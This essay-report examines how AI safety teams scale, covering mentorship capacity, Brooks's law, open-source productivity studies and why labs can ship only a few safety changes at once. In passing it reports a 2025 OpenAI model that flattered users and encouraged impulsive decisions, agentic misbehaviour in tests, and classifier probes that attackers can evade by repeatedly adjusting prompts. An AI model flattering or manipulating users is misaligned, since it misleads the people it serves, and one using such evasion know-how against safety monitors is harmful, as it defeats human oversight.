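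Eight or 16 scholars is far more than the three juniors in the example, but they need much less from Nanda than complete beginners would, because he tries to choose people who can already work fairly independently. In 2025, about 32 candidates did a five-week online trial, and he admitted about eight of them to 12 weeks of in-person research. He often doesn't read the scholars' code and hopes it isn't full of bugs. Other people have usually done much of the training before the scholars arrive, and future employers will have to do more afterwards.

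Even so, Nanda's results suggest that one mentor can do a lot. By 2025, one of his former scholars led a team at Google DeepMind and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. If they count as seniors, he helped train at least three in roughly three years, twice the 1.5 in the first row of the table. But he is an unusually keen mentor and chose from very strong applicants. The three also work for two different employers, and a lab that relied on its own mentors would keep only some of the people they trained.

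In 2024, many of the people MATS interviewed wanted about five iterators for each amplifier, which is more than the three juniors in the example but fewer than Nanda's eight.

Academic mathematics has a much longer record. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. The numbers of students they trained fit a mixture of two groups, one that trained hardly any and one that averaged about ten over a career, or one every three years if a career lasts 30 years. The share of mathematicians in the second group changed a great deal with the world wars and the later growth of academic funding, but the group's average stayed close to ten. This pattern would arise if each mentor could handle only so many students and the discipline grew by adding mentors, but custom or a fixed number of funded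 places per professor could also produce it.

Kidd still considers mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. Yet 275 people applied to mentor in one MATS summer programme, which turned away about 80% of them. He estimated that at least 100, and perhaps 150, of the rejected mentors were good enough, and he has passed such names on to other programmes. Plenty of competent people seem willing to mentor part-time for a few months when someone else pays for the scholars and their offices. This suggests that a shortage of places and funding limits short programmes at least as much as a shortage of willing mentors, though it doesn't show that these mentors could each bring three juniors to seniority while doing a full-time research job.

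### Does a better mentor produce better researchers?

Good students seek out good supervisors, so a professor with successful students may have taught them little. Randomly assigning students to supervisors would show how much the supervisor matters, but universities don't do this with doctoral students. The closest substitute comes from Nazi Germany, where the government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors soon after taking power.

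Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates at German universities between 1923 and 1938. About 18% of the country's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, though Göttingen lost ten of its 17 and Hamburg lost none of its eight. Waldinger compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that did not. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between departments, and it identifies the causal effect of losing professors as long as the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

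Raising the average quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation, measured by citations of their work, made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and ten points more likely to become a full professor. Across all the students, 24% published their dissertation in a top journal and 19% became full professors. According to Times Higher Education, the students whose careers suffered most were those whose supervisors had been highly cited.

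Established researchers depend more on their co-authors than on their local department. *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger's companion study of the same dismissals, found that the quality of a professor's department did not affect the professor's productivity, while the quality of their co-authors, wherever they worked, had a strong effect. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly and found that their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. If a star had 20 regular co-authors, the combined loss would equal the work of 1 to 1.6 researchers. These deaths provide good causal evidence about the effect of colleagues, but not about training, because the co-authors were already established.

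This suggests that a lab's newcomers need good researchers nearby, while its senior staff can get much of what they need from collaborators elsewhere.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied what the best mentors pass on, using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, except that one mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They then looked at students who had graduated before the prize, when nobody could have chosen the mentor for it. Students of future prizewinners were about five times as likely to win prizes themselves in the raw data, and about twice as likely after controls for other differences.

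Students of future prizewinners had fewer papers and citations than students of the other mentors for roughly the first ten years after graduation, then overtook them. That would make sense if their mentors had taught them judgement, which pays off over several projects. If the same is true in AI safety, a lab that assesses mentors by what their juniors publish in the first two years could reward the wrong ones. The study can't rule out that talented students had noticed something about the future prizewinners that the 11 measures missed.

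### What happens when more juniors share a mentor

The evidence that good mentors matter doesn't show how many juniors each one can supervise. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the most famous doctoral supervisors are often the worst because they are too busy, and several of the academic studies fit that view.

Malmgren and colleagues compared the real family tree of mathematicians with random trees that kept everyone's graduation year and number of students but shuffled who had taught whom. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people over their career went on to train 37% more people than expected. Among mentors who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more people than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer. The data fit two explanations. Busy mentors may have given each student less attention as their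 careers went on, or students who hoped to build large groups may have preferred mentors whose careers were still rising.

*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger study, covering 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. It measured group size by counting how many people a mentor trained in the five years before and after a student graduated, then compared students from the largest quarter of groups with those from the smallest quarter. In the 1990s, the rate at which students went on to train at least one student of their own was 30% to 40% lower in the big groups. However, those who did so tended to earn more citations and train more students than their counterparts from small groups.

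The amount of attention each student gets from their mentor could explain both results. In big groups, the students who stayed had written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out. In small groups there was no noticeable difference, perhaps because the mentor had time for everyone. Ma and colleagues also found that students did less well when their mentor had more students.

None of these findings about group size is clearly causal. Xing and colleagues matched students on several measures, including their early publications and the mentor's record, but students who join big groups may still want different careers from those who join small ones. Waldinger's causal estimates above concern the quality of professors, not the number of students each one had. The evidence that it matters who trains a newcomer is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many newcomers can share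 a trainer.

Even if the drop in survival is causal, a team shouldn't necessarily keep its groups small. A student cares about their own chance of success, p, while a team that wants more seniors cares about pk. When p is 30% to 40% lower in a big group, that group still produces more survivors if it is more than about 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as the small one. In the model, doubling k from 3 to 6 while cutting p by 35% raises growth from 31% to 39% a year. But each junior would be much less likely to succeed, and the team would have to pay twice as many trainees to get 30% more new seniors.

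### How a lab differs from a doctoral programme

Some of these numbers would probably be better in an AI lab. Xing and colleagues count anyone who never trains a student as a dropout, even a chemist with an excellent career in industry. Many capable people also leave academia because universities have few permanent posts, whereas an AI lab can promote everyone who is ready if the company allows it. A junior at a lab also works with other experienced people and can switch mentors more easily than a doctoral student.

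Training can also be much shorter than a doctorate. Nanda has only an undergraduate degree and had worked on interpretability for about four years when he gave his interview at 26. He took over his team within months of joining Google DeepMind, after its leader stepped down. He says people can very quickly become some of the most experienced in a young, fast-growing field, for reasons that have little to do with ability. So a small T could mean that people are learning fast, or only that few people in the field have more experience.

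Labs may have more trouble producing people who can set a new research agenda. Nanda thinks doctoral programmes are often better for this, because students can do what they want with little support, and some thrive. He says people in industry usually learn more engineering but have less freedom, though teams vary so much that the choice of team matters more than the setting. Ma and colleagues similarly found that students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small part of their career's work with them. Students in big groups did benefit from writing papers with their mentor, but that finding covers only the training period. Close guidance early on and real independence later would fit both results.

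A lab under pressure to ship products has good reason to keep its junior researchers working on their mentor's agenda. Most of them may then learn to carry out research plans without learning to make their own.

### Stretching mentors further

An experienced researcher can take on more newcomers if juniors help teach them. Nanda advises people who want help to contact someone who joined his team in the last six months, because they have more free time and can often mentor a newcomer quite well. Recent hires can teach the tools and help with code, so the senior researcher can focus on decisions that require taste.

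Research managers can take over another part of the work by helping juniors plan, noticing when someone is stuck, checking that agreed tasks get done and sorting out problems between colleagues. At MATS, staff do this alongside the outside mentors who guide the science. Google DeepMind has also separated the jobs of people manager and research lead, so the person who handles a researcher's career does not have to be the best scientist on the team.

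Suppose a senior researcher has nine hours a week for mentoring and each junior needs three, half for research decisions and half for everything else. The senior can take three juniors, or six if a manager handles everything else. One manager could support three such seniors, spending 27 hours a week on their 18 juniors. In the model, raising k from 3 to 6 lifts growth from 31% to 55% a year if p stays at 0.5. If juniors learn less from the shorter meetings and p drops to 0.3, growth is still 36%, and the benefit disappears only if p falls to 0.25.

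The gain from adding a manager depends on how mentors currently spend their time. A senior researcher who spends half of each meeting on schedules and reassurance could hand over a lot. Nanda already uses his meetings mainly for prioritisation and research judgement, so a manager could probably take over little of his work.

Managers are also in short supply. Kidd told Into AI Safety that relatively few MATS alumni had taken such jobs, and that the field has more programmes for founders than for amplifiers. Some of the best amplifiers have no advanced technical degree, so labs can recruit well beyond the small group of people who could lead the research.

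## Does adding people slow a research team down, as Brooks's law says of software?

A lab with enough good people, and enough mentors to train them, still has to get them to work together. The best-known warning about this is Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which argued that managers were wrong to treat people and months as interchangeable. His conclusion, now called Brooks's law, was that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

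Brooks's law is about late software projects, but people often cite it for teams that aren't late and don't write software. Whether it applies to those teams depends on which of Brooks's reasons still hold.

### Why extra people can delay a project

Someone experienced has to teach each newcomer the technology, the project's aims and the plan of work. During this training, newcomers take up more of their colleagues' time than they save. The total training time rises in proportion to the number of newcomers.

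People also have to keep their work consistent with everyone else's. If each person's part of a task must be coordinated separately with every other person's, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. That is one pair for two people, three for three and six for four, so the coordination work grows much faster than the team.

Some tasks can't be divided. Brooks compared them to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Debugging is often like this, because a programmer may have to fix one error before the next one shows up. Brooks concluded that the tasks that must happen in sequence set a project's minimum length, and that the number of independent tasks sets the maximum number of people who can usefully work on it.

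Brooks's worked example is more favourable to hiring than the law he uses it to support. Three people plan to do 12 person-months of work in four months, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months then remain, so the three would finish after five months, one month late. If the manager instead adds two people and one of the original three spends a month training them, the other two do two person-months of work that month. The team of five then needs another 1.4 months for the remaining seven person-months. The project finishes after 4.4 months, which is late but earlier than if nobody had joined.

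Brooks says the enlarged team finishes just as late as the original one, because it must also divide up the work again and test the result for longer. He doesn't estimate how much time this extra work takes, but it would have to use up about three more person-months for his conclusion to hold. Even without this extra work, adding people raises the staff time needed to finish the project from nine person-months to 12.

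### When everyone has to talk to everyone

The pair formula is the part of Brooks's argument that could limit a team's size permanently. Ten people form 45 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. To see what this could do to output, suppose each person loses 1% of their working time for every colleague on the team. If one unit is what a person produces when working alone, a team of n people produces:

n × (1 − 0.01 × (n − 1))

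Total output peaks at about 50 people, who together produce 25.5 units and spend nearly half their time on coordination. Growing the team from 40 people to 50 adds only 1.1 units, and every hire after the fifty-first reduces output. In this example, the returns exponent, λ, falls as the team grows, from about 0.9 for a team of ten to 0.67 for a team of 25 and close to zero for a team of 50.

The team size at the peak depends on the 1% figure, which is invented. At 0.5% the peak would come at about 100 people, and at 2% at about 25. But the assumption that everyone must talk to everyone matters much more. If a team of 50 splits into five groups of ten and only the leads talk across groups, it has 235 links instead of 1,225.

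| Team size | Links if everyone talks to everyone | Output | Links in groups of ten | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.1 | 45 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 190 | 16.2 | 91 | 18.2 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25.5 | 235 | 45.3 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.0 | 495 | 90.1 |

If each link still takes the same amount of time, 100 people produce one unit of work as a single team and about 90 units in groups of ten. Coordination would take up all of the leads' time only at 92 groups, or 920 people.

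This is too optimistic, because it assumes that people rarely need anything from another group. If a researcher's question has to go through two leads to reach the person who knows the answer, the leads spend time passing it on, and the answer may arrive late or garbled. Groups save time only if the work splits into parts that don't depend much on one another, which software engineers call modules.

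Real teams seem to get some of this benefit. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) describes a 2009 study of open-source software by Adams and colleagues. Beyond about ten developers, coordination effort grew more slowly than team size, probably because the developers had split up to work on separate modules. Beyond some larger size, it began to rise steeply again. Splitting a team can therefore postpone the problem for a long time but may not remove it.

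### Simulations of late projects

Researchers have simulated late software projects because a company can't run the same project twice, once with extra staff and once without. *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)* (Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif, 1992) describes a simulation model, built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, that connects the stages of a software project with its managers' decisions. In a model of this kind, a delay can lead managers to hire, and the time spent training the new staff then affects the schedule.

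In simulations by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, adding people to a late project raised its cost much more reliably than it delayed completion. Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) similarly found in *Brooks' Law Revisited* that added staff always made the project more expensive, but delayed it only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence. Otherwise, the schedule could have enough time left to absorb the newcomers.

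Staffing can still have a large effect. In the simulations in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989), a project's cost and duration could rise by 40% or more depending on how fast people left, how fast the company replaced them and how fast the replacements learned the work.

These results depend on what the modellers assumed about training time and the order of tasks, so they are best read as a check on Brooks's reasoning. They suggest that the factors he identified do raise costs but cause delay only under certain conditions. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, reports that Brooks was still defending the law twenty years later as "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth". McConnell doubted it, arguing that the law applies only to a project's final phases and that managers often can't tell whether they have reached them.

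A permanent safety team has no final phase, and ramp-up time hardly matters if newcomers stay for years. But coordination takes time every week for as long as the team stays large.

### Do larger open-source teams produce less per person?

Open-source projects keep a public record of every change and who made it, so researchers can compare output with team size across many projects. Two groups, both with members at ETH Zurich, did this and reached opposite conclusions.

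Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 software projects. They compared the number of developers active in each five-day period with the number of commits (saved batches of changes). On average, commits grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so periods with twice as many developers had about 2.5 times as many commits. The effect was strongest in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers.

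They proposed two explanations. One person's commit may prompt another's, for instance when someone fixes a bug in new code. Or a larger group may be more likely to include one of the rare people who produce a huge amount. In the second case, nobody needs to make anyone else more productive, and a lab that already hires its strongest applicants first would benefit little.

In a study of 58 large, popular software projects, Scholtes and colleagues found that output per person fell as teams grew. The projects had more than 580,000 commits by over 30,000 developers. The researchers measured output by the number of characters changed each week, and counted anyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days as a team member.

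| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, most with fewer than 50 contributors | 58, each with at least 50 |
| Measure of output | Commits | Characters changed |
| Who counts as the team | People active in the same five days | People active in the last 295 days |
| Effect of doubling the team on total output | Up about 150% | Up about 10% |

The 10% figure comes from their steepest estimate, in which output per team member falls as the team grows, in proportion to team size to the power −0.86. Total output therefore grows in proportion to team size to the power 0.14.

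Scholtes and colleagues objected that commits are a poor measure, because most are small and developers in large teams tend to split their work into smaller ones to avoid clashing with colleagues. Scholtes and colleagues also argued that since every active developer makes at least one commit, the total must grow at least in proportion to the team. Maillart and Sornette's reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), refuted this last argument with a counterexample in which five developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86. Every developer makes at least one commit, but five times as many people make only 2.7 times as many commits.

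In a study by Scholtes and colleagues, how much output per person fell as teams grew depended more on who counted as part of the team than on how output was measured. When they divided weekly output by the number of people active that week, output per person was inversely proportional to team size raised to the power 0.24 for commits and 0.36 for characters. When they divided it by the number of people active in the last 295 days, the powers were 0.75 and 0.86.

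Both definitions can mislead. Just before a release, more people may be active and each may do more, so a five-day window can make larger groups look more productive when the deadline caused both changes. With the 295-day window, someone who fixed one bug in January still counts as a team member in September. A project that attracts many casual helpers will then seem to have an unproductive team, even if its regular developers work as fast as ever. Scholtes and colleagues found that the decline remained when they left out people who had made only one commit, but they still counted those who had made two or three.

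Maillart and Sornette thought the two sets of results might both be right. They wrote that theirs held for no more than 30 to 50 people working at the same time, while those of Scholtes and colleagues might hold for larger projects. If so, each group's method should give the other group's answer when applied to the other group's projects. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* and found that it mostly did not. With Sornette's method, output grew faster than the team in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, output grew more slowly than the team in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could locate (five others were missing).

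Gut and Goldman also found a bias in each method. To reproduce the 2014 results, they had to discard every period in which the relationship between output and team size was not statistically significant. This removes weak relationships and so raises the average. Scholtes and colleagues included the first days of each project, when developers often upload code they wrote earlier. These uploads look like a large burst of output by a tiny team.

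Correcting these problems narrowed the gap but did not close it. Across both sets of projects, output grew faster than the team in 85% of cases by Sornette's corrected method and 37% by Scholtes's, so the conclusion still depends largely on the method.

### What the larger sample adds

In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, including all three researchers from the 2015 study, tried to avoid some of these problems. They chose 201 projects to cover the full range of team sizes, from two people to 1,711, and measured team size and output over the same 42-week periods. They also compared eight measures of output, most of which were very closely correlated.

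Doubling a team reduced average output per member by 22% to 30%, after adjusting for how many people's code each developer edited and how much of their editing was on other people's code. This implies that doubling a team still raises its total output by 40% to 56%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.65, or clearly diminishing returns. Studies like this one are often cited as evidence for Brooks's law, but Brooks made a much stronger claim about late projects.

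Developers who spent more of their time changing other people's code produced less, as one would expect if working on someone else's part of a project requires extra coordination. But developers who edited the code of a larger number of colleagues produced more. Contact with colleagues may make developers more productive, or the most productive developers may work on more of the project. A manager who cut every link between groups to reduce coordination might therefore also lose the benefits of contact.

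In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on ten projects using four tools to extract the data. Output per person fell with team size with all four tools, but the amount varied a lot by measure. For commits, it fell roughly as team size to the power 0.5. For an estimate of the mental effort needed to write the code, it fell as team size to the power 1.0 to 1.2, which would mean that total output stays flat or declines as the team grows. The original data for the same ten projects gave a power of only 0.35 on that measure. The decline in output per person therefore looks solid, but these projects don't give a reliable value for λ.

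None of these studies assigned people to teams at random. Large projects may be older and have only difficult problems left, or they may attract more contributors who have little time to give. Lab employees work full-time and answer to a manager, so the fall in output per person could be smaller at a lab. It could also be larger, because open-source developers choose their own tasks and can avoid the ones that need the most coordination.

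### Coordination cost and reduced effort

Output per person can fall in a large group because people get in each other's way or because they try less hard. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann saw the combined result in rope-pulling experiments published in 1913. The more people pulled together, the less each contributed on average, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect. According to Scholtes and colleagues, Ringelmann mainly blamed the difficulty of coordinating the pull, but also thought motivation might suffer. Later psychologists studied the loss of effort as "social loafing" and generally attributed it to situations where individuals can't be held accountable for their own share.

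An experimenter can separate coordination problems from reduced effort by having someone pull a rope alone while believing that others are pulling too. There is nobody to coordinate with, so any drop in force must come from reduced effort. Records of software changes don't allow such a clean test. Scholtes and colleagues found that output per person fell fastest in projects where the number of colleagues whose code each developer had to build on grew fastest. This suggests that coordination problems are a cause, but it doesn't rule out reduced effort. Maillart and Sornette add that loafing is hard even to define among volunteers who never had to contribute.

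A lab needs to know whether coordination or reduced effort is slowing its team, because the remedies differ. Splitting a team of 50 into five groups reduces the need for coordination, but if each group shares responsibility for a vague goal, people may still leave the work to others. Giving every project a named owner encourages effort but doesn't help a researcher who must consult 20 people before running an experiment. Safety researchers usually care deeply about their work and put their names on their papers, so reduced effort is probably the smaller problem in research. It may be more serious in monitoring or review, where many people share a duty and nobody gets credit when nothing goes wrong.

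### Which safety work resembles a late software project?

Of a safety team's work, testing a model just before its release most resembles the late software projects that Brooks's law describes. The release date is fixed, the final tests can't start until the model is nearly finished, and the people who know the testing tools are already busy. If a newcomer takes three weeks to learn the tools and uses a third of one colleague's time while learning, the colleague loses one week of work. A newcomer who joins four weeks before the release does one week of useful work, so the team gains nothing overall. One who joins eight weeks before does five, for a net gain of four weeks.

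Some safety work is easy to divide. A specialist in biological weapons and a specialist in hacking can test the same model separately. It is harder to divide the decision about whether their combined results make the model too dangerous to release, because the company needs one consistent answer. Adding safeguards to a product also needs close coordination when several teams must change the same model.

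Independent research papers are at the other extreme. Neel Nanda's 16 scholars worked in pairs, each with its own project. If every scholar dealt only with their partner and with Nanda, the 17 people had 24 working links, instead of the 136 they would have had if everyone worked with everyone else. Adding more pairs would barely have affected the existing ones, except by taking up Nanda's time. When work is organised this way, mentorship capacity runs out long before coordination becomes a problem.

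Researchers who work separately may duplicate each other's experiments without knowing it, which is how Charles Jones explains why λ is below 1. Regular meetings reduce duplication but take time. Some coordination is therefore worthwhile even for independent papers, and a team that reports very few meetings isn't necessarily well organised.

Much research at labs falls between these extremes. Two interpretability projects may address unrelated questions but depend on the same code and the same few engineers. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 warned that many developers would struggle in a codebase as large as a lab's, which suggests that new engineers would take a long time to become productive. The jobs that Rohin Shah described as hard to fill at Google DeepMind also involve more software engineering than they did two years earlier. As safety work depends more on shared software, Brooks's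 argument applies to more of it.

Two accounts from people in the field fit this picture, though neither gives the hours that researchers spent coordinating before and after their team grew. The 2024 interviewees said that organisations begin to need help with management at around 20 people. Growing coordination work could explain that, but so could the work of recruiting and supporting junior staff. Google DeepMind has divided its safety work among several teams and separated the jobs of people manager and research lead, as one would expect if it were trying to limit the number of links between people. A lab could roughly estimate its coordination time from its own calendars. If time in meetings per person keeps rising with headcount, the team is still behaving like one large group, even if its organisation chart divides it into smaller ones.

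## Why can a large safety team change only a few things in a model at a time?

Splitting a safety team into small groups reduces the time people spend coordinating, but many of the groups' projects still have to go into the same product. A new safeguard protects users only once it is in the company's model or the software around it, and other teams want to change those too. Rohin Shah thinks this holds back Google DeepMind's safety work more than a lack of ideas does.

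### One model, about a hundred requirements

Shah described the problem in his interview with 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin recorded on December 4, 2025, giving his own opinions and not Google's. An AI company has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how its model responds. The model has to follow instructions, behave safely, run fast and work in several languages, and Shah guessed that there are about 100 such requirements. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage others. Checking for this takes a long time, so although the company could do many things to improve safety, there are "only a few things that we can do at any given time".

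Even a small risk of damage adds up over 100 requirements. If a change has a 1% chance of harming each one, independently of the rest, it has a 63% chance of harming at least one. If the chance is 0.1% each, the chance of harming at least one is still about 10%. The 1% and 0.1% figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a team might spend longer checking a change than making it.

Training a model on safety examples can damage its general ability. Researchers have measured this loss, which they call the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two safety datasets in which greater gains in safety came with greater losses in ability. Some training methods reduce the tax, but a small loss remains.

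Conversely, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on step-by-step reasoning can severely weaken its safety. A safety team therefore has to check other teams' changes as well as its own.

### Changes that go wrong together

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. In April 2025 it combined several changes that had each looked good, including one that rewarded the model for responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check.

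Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since five changes form ten pairs and 20 form 190. Still, the account doesn't support a strict reading of Shah's limit, because OpenAI had released five major updates to that model in about a year, often with many adjustments in each. A company can evidently make more than a few changes at once if it accepts a higher risk that they will interact badly.

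A fix can also be delayed if a team finds the problem after the next model has started training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins so often. A reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about such creatures, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use that personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, so it had to add a written instruction to its coding tool to suppress the goblins. This habit was harmless, but a team that discovers a dangerous one at the same stage would also have to either patch the model from outside or wait for more training.

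An obvious fix, such as deleting the training examples that show a bad behaviour, may not work. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. Google DeepMind found that this stage and the initial training before it seem to cause most of Gemini's safety properties. It then tested deletion on a version of Gemini that often denied it was 2026. Its researchers used 10,000 prompts, about 7% of which had responses that mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with another model's removed the confusion. The results are preliminary, and the researchers still don't know exactly which features of the remaining data carried the behaviour.

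Some unexpected side effects are helpful. Anthropic added descriptions of software tools to its safety training, and this substantially reduced the model's misbehaviour in tests where it acted as an agent, even though the tools were no use for the training tasks. Staff still have to discover helpful side effects by testing, so these don't make the work faster.

### Research and implementation are different jobs

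Implementation work means building a known safety measure into a production model without damaging the model's other qualities. Shah said his team lacked implementers more than ideas because this work takes so much checking.

In late 2025, MATS Research found that safety research and implementation are separate jobs at the leading labs. Researchers test new approaches, and implementers turn them into production systems that must also meet all the other requirements. Outsiders can't study implementation, and it requires software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. This helps explain why labs so often fill implementation jobs from within. A fellowship that trains hundreds of alignment researchers may do little for a team that mainly lacks engineers who know how Gemini is built.

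In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that Google DeepMind's safety team now focuses more on "landing things in production". The team had previously avoided Gemini's day-to-day safety problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed unlike the risks of future systems. A newer group, Deep Alignment, now looks for projects that should still help with future models and works with the Gemini teams to put them into the current one. The safety team changed its approach partly because it came to think that current models resemble the ones that will speed up AI research.

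Frontier Safety, the work on severe risks, has also spread beyond the safety team, which did much of it alone in August 2024. Shah and Farquhar say it now involves "a huge number of teams across Google". A count of the safety team's members therefore misses many people who do safety work, and the team's output depends on colleagues it doesn't manage.

In the accompanying job advertisement, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) predict that a growing share of the team's effort will go into implementation. Some of the jobs depend more on engineering than on research experience. They also say that more people would speed up the team's work. Recruiters can be expected to say this, but it shows that the team's leaders don't think the limit on changes makes hiring pointless. The leaders also plan to continue long-term research on aligning very powerful systems, much of which doesn't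 have to wait to be included in the next Gemini.

Anthropic's public material shows a similar division of labour. One of its safety research teams works with a larger Safeguards organisation, which is responsible for building and deploying protections. Anthropic has also advertised for engineers to turn experimental safety techniques into "robust, scalable systems". This is weaker evidence about how many changes a model can take at once, because such jobs would exist however many safety changes the company could make at a time.

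### How one shared step limits the whole team

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, to work out how much faster a job gets when several processors share it. If a fraction s of the job can't be shared, n processors speed it up by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

The same arithmetic applies to people if n is the size of the enlarged team divided by its present size. Suppose a safeguard takes ten weeks to get from idea to release. Seven of those weeks are work that more people could share, such as writing code and building tests. The other three go on a training run, final checks and a gradual release, which take the same time regardless of team size. Doubling the staff cuts the seven weeks to three and a half, so the total falls to six and a half weeks and the work goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even with unlimited staff, the total couldn't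 fall below three weeks, so the work could go at most about 3.3 times as fast.

| Share of the work that can't be shared | Speed-up with twice the staff | With ten times the staff | With unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |

The 30% figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If it is right, the returns exponent, λ, is about 0.62 for the first doubling of the team, 0.45 for the second and 0.29 for the third. These values are optimistic because the formula leaves out newcomers' need for training and the time people lose to coordination.

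Amdahl's law gives the time needed for one safeguard. Without Shah's limit, a team with twice the staff could instead work on twice as many safeguards at once, each taking ten weeks, and ship twice as many a year. If the company can handle only four safety changes at a time, it ships about 21 a year at ten weeks each. Doubling the staff raises this to 32, because each change then takes six and a half weeks. More hiring could not raise it above about 69.

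A lab can also shorten the step that people can't share. For the original team, halving this three-week step would save a week and a half, while doubling the staff would save three and a half weeks. For a team ten times as large, a safeguard takes 3.7 weeks. Doubling that team would save only two or three days, but halving the fixed step would still save a week and a half. The larger the team, the more it should prefer engineers who speed up testing to researchers who propose more changes. Google DeepMind has started to speed up testing with AI agents that compare versions of a model and quickly show researchers how a technique has changed its behaviour. Shah and Farquhar report that these agents have already helped several Deep Alignment projects.

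### Safeguards outside the model

Some safeguards don't change the model's weights. Shah said filters that run outside the model are much easier to update, and that staff can aim them at specific prompts or problems. When OpenAI's model became too flattering, the company reduced much of the harm by changing the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night. Going back to the previous version of the model took about another 24 hours. But Shah doesn't think filters can replace changes to the model.

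Some filters use probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect dangerous prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probe made fewer errors than a language model asked to judge the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini.

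This still took a lot of work. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training them on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers had to design new kinds of probe. They also had to avoid blocking security professionals, whose requests look much like attackers'. If a million prompts include 100 attacks, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts raises about 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one works.

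The probes didn't change the model's weights, but Shah and Farquhar still called them "quite a complex change in production" because they affected many parts of Google's infrastructure. A filter doesn't risk making Gemini worse at translation, but it has to be fast, cheap and accurate, and other teams have to help install it. A simple monitor that alerts staff is easier. Shah also listed evaluations, metrics and training datasets as fairly easy for a company to adopt, although a dataset sometimes makes the model worse at something unrelated. A larger team could produce more of these before reaching the limit on changes to the model.

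### Who decides which changes go in

If a model has room for only a few changes, a safety team's output depends on how many of them it is allowed to make. Suppose a release can include 20 changes and the company allots four to safety. If the safety team already has six changes ready, allotting it a fifth would increase the number of safety changes by a quarter with no new staff, while hiring a quarter more people would add none.

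Shah's team can advise but can't block a release. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who can recommend against the launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule that recommendation. Dragan used to lead safety and now co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. Someone with her background in that job could help get more safety measures into the model than several extra researchers would.

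Shah knows how Gemini is built far better than outside critics do. But as a Google employee, he has some reason to describe slow progress as a technical problem when it may partly be a choice. He acknowledged that companies try to keep the time before a launch short, and that his team can ask for only a limited amount of extra time to run tests. A company willing to release its models later could check more changes.

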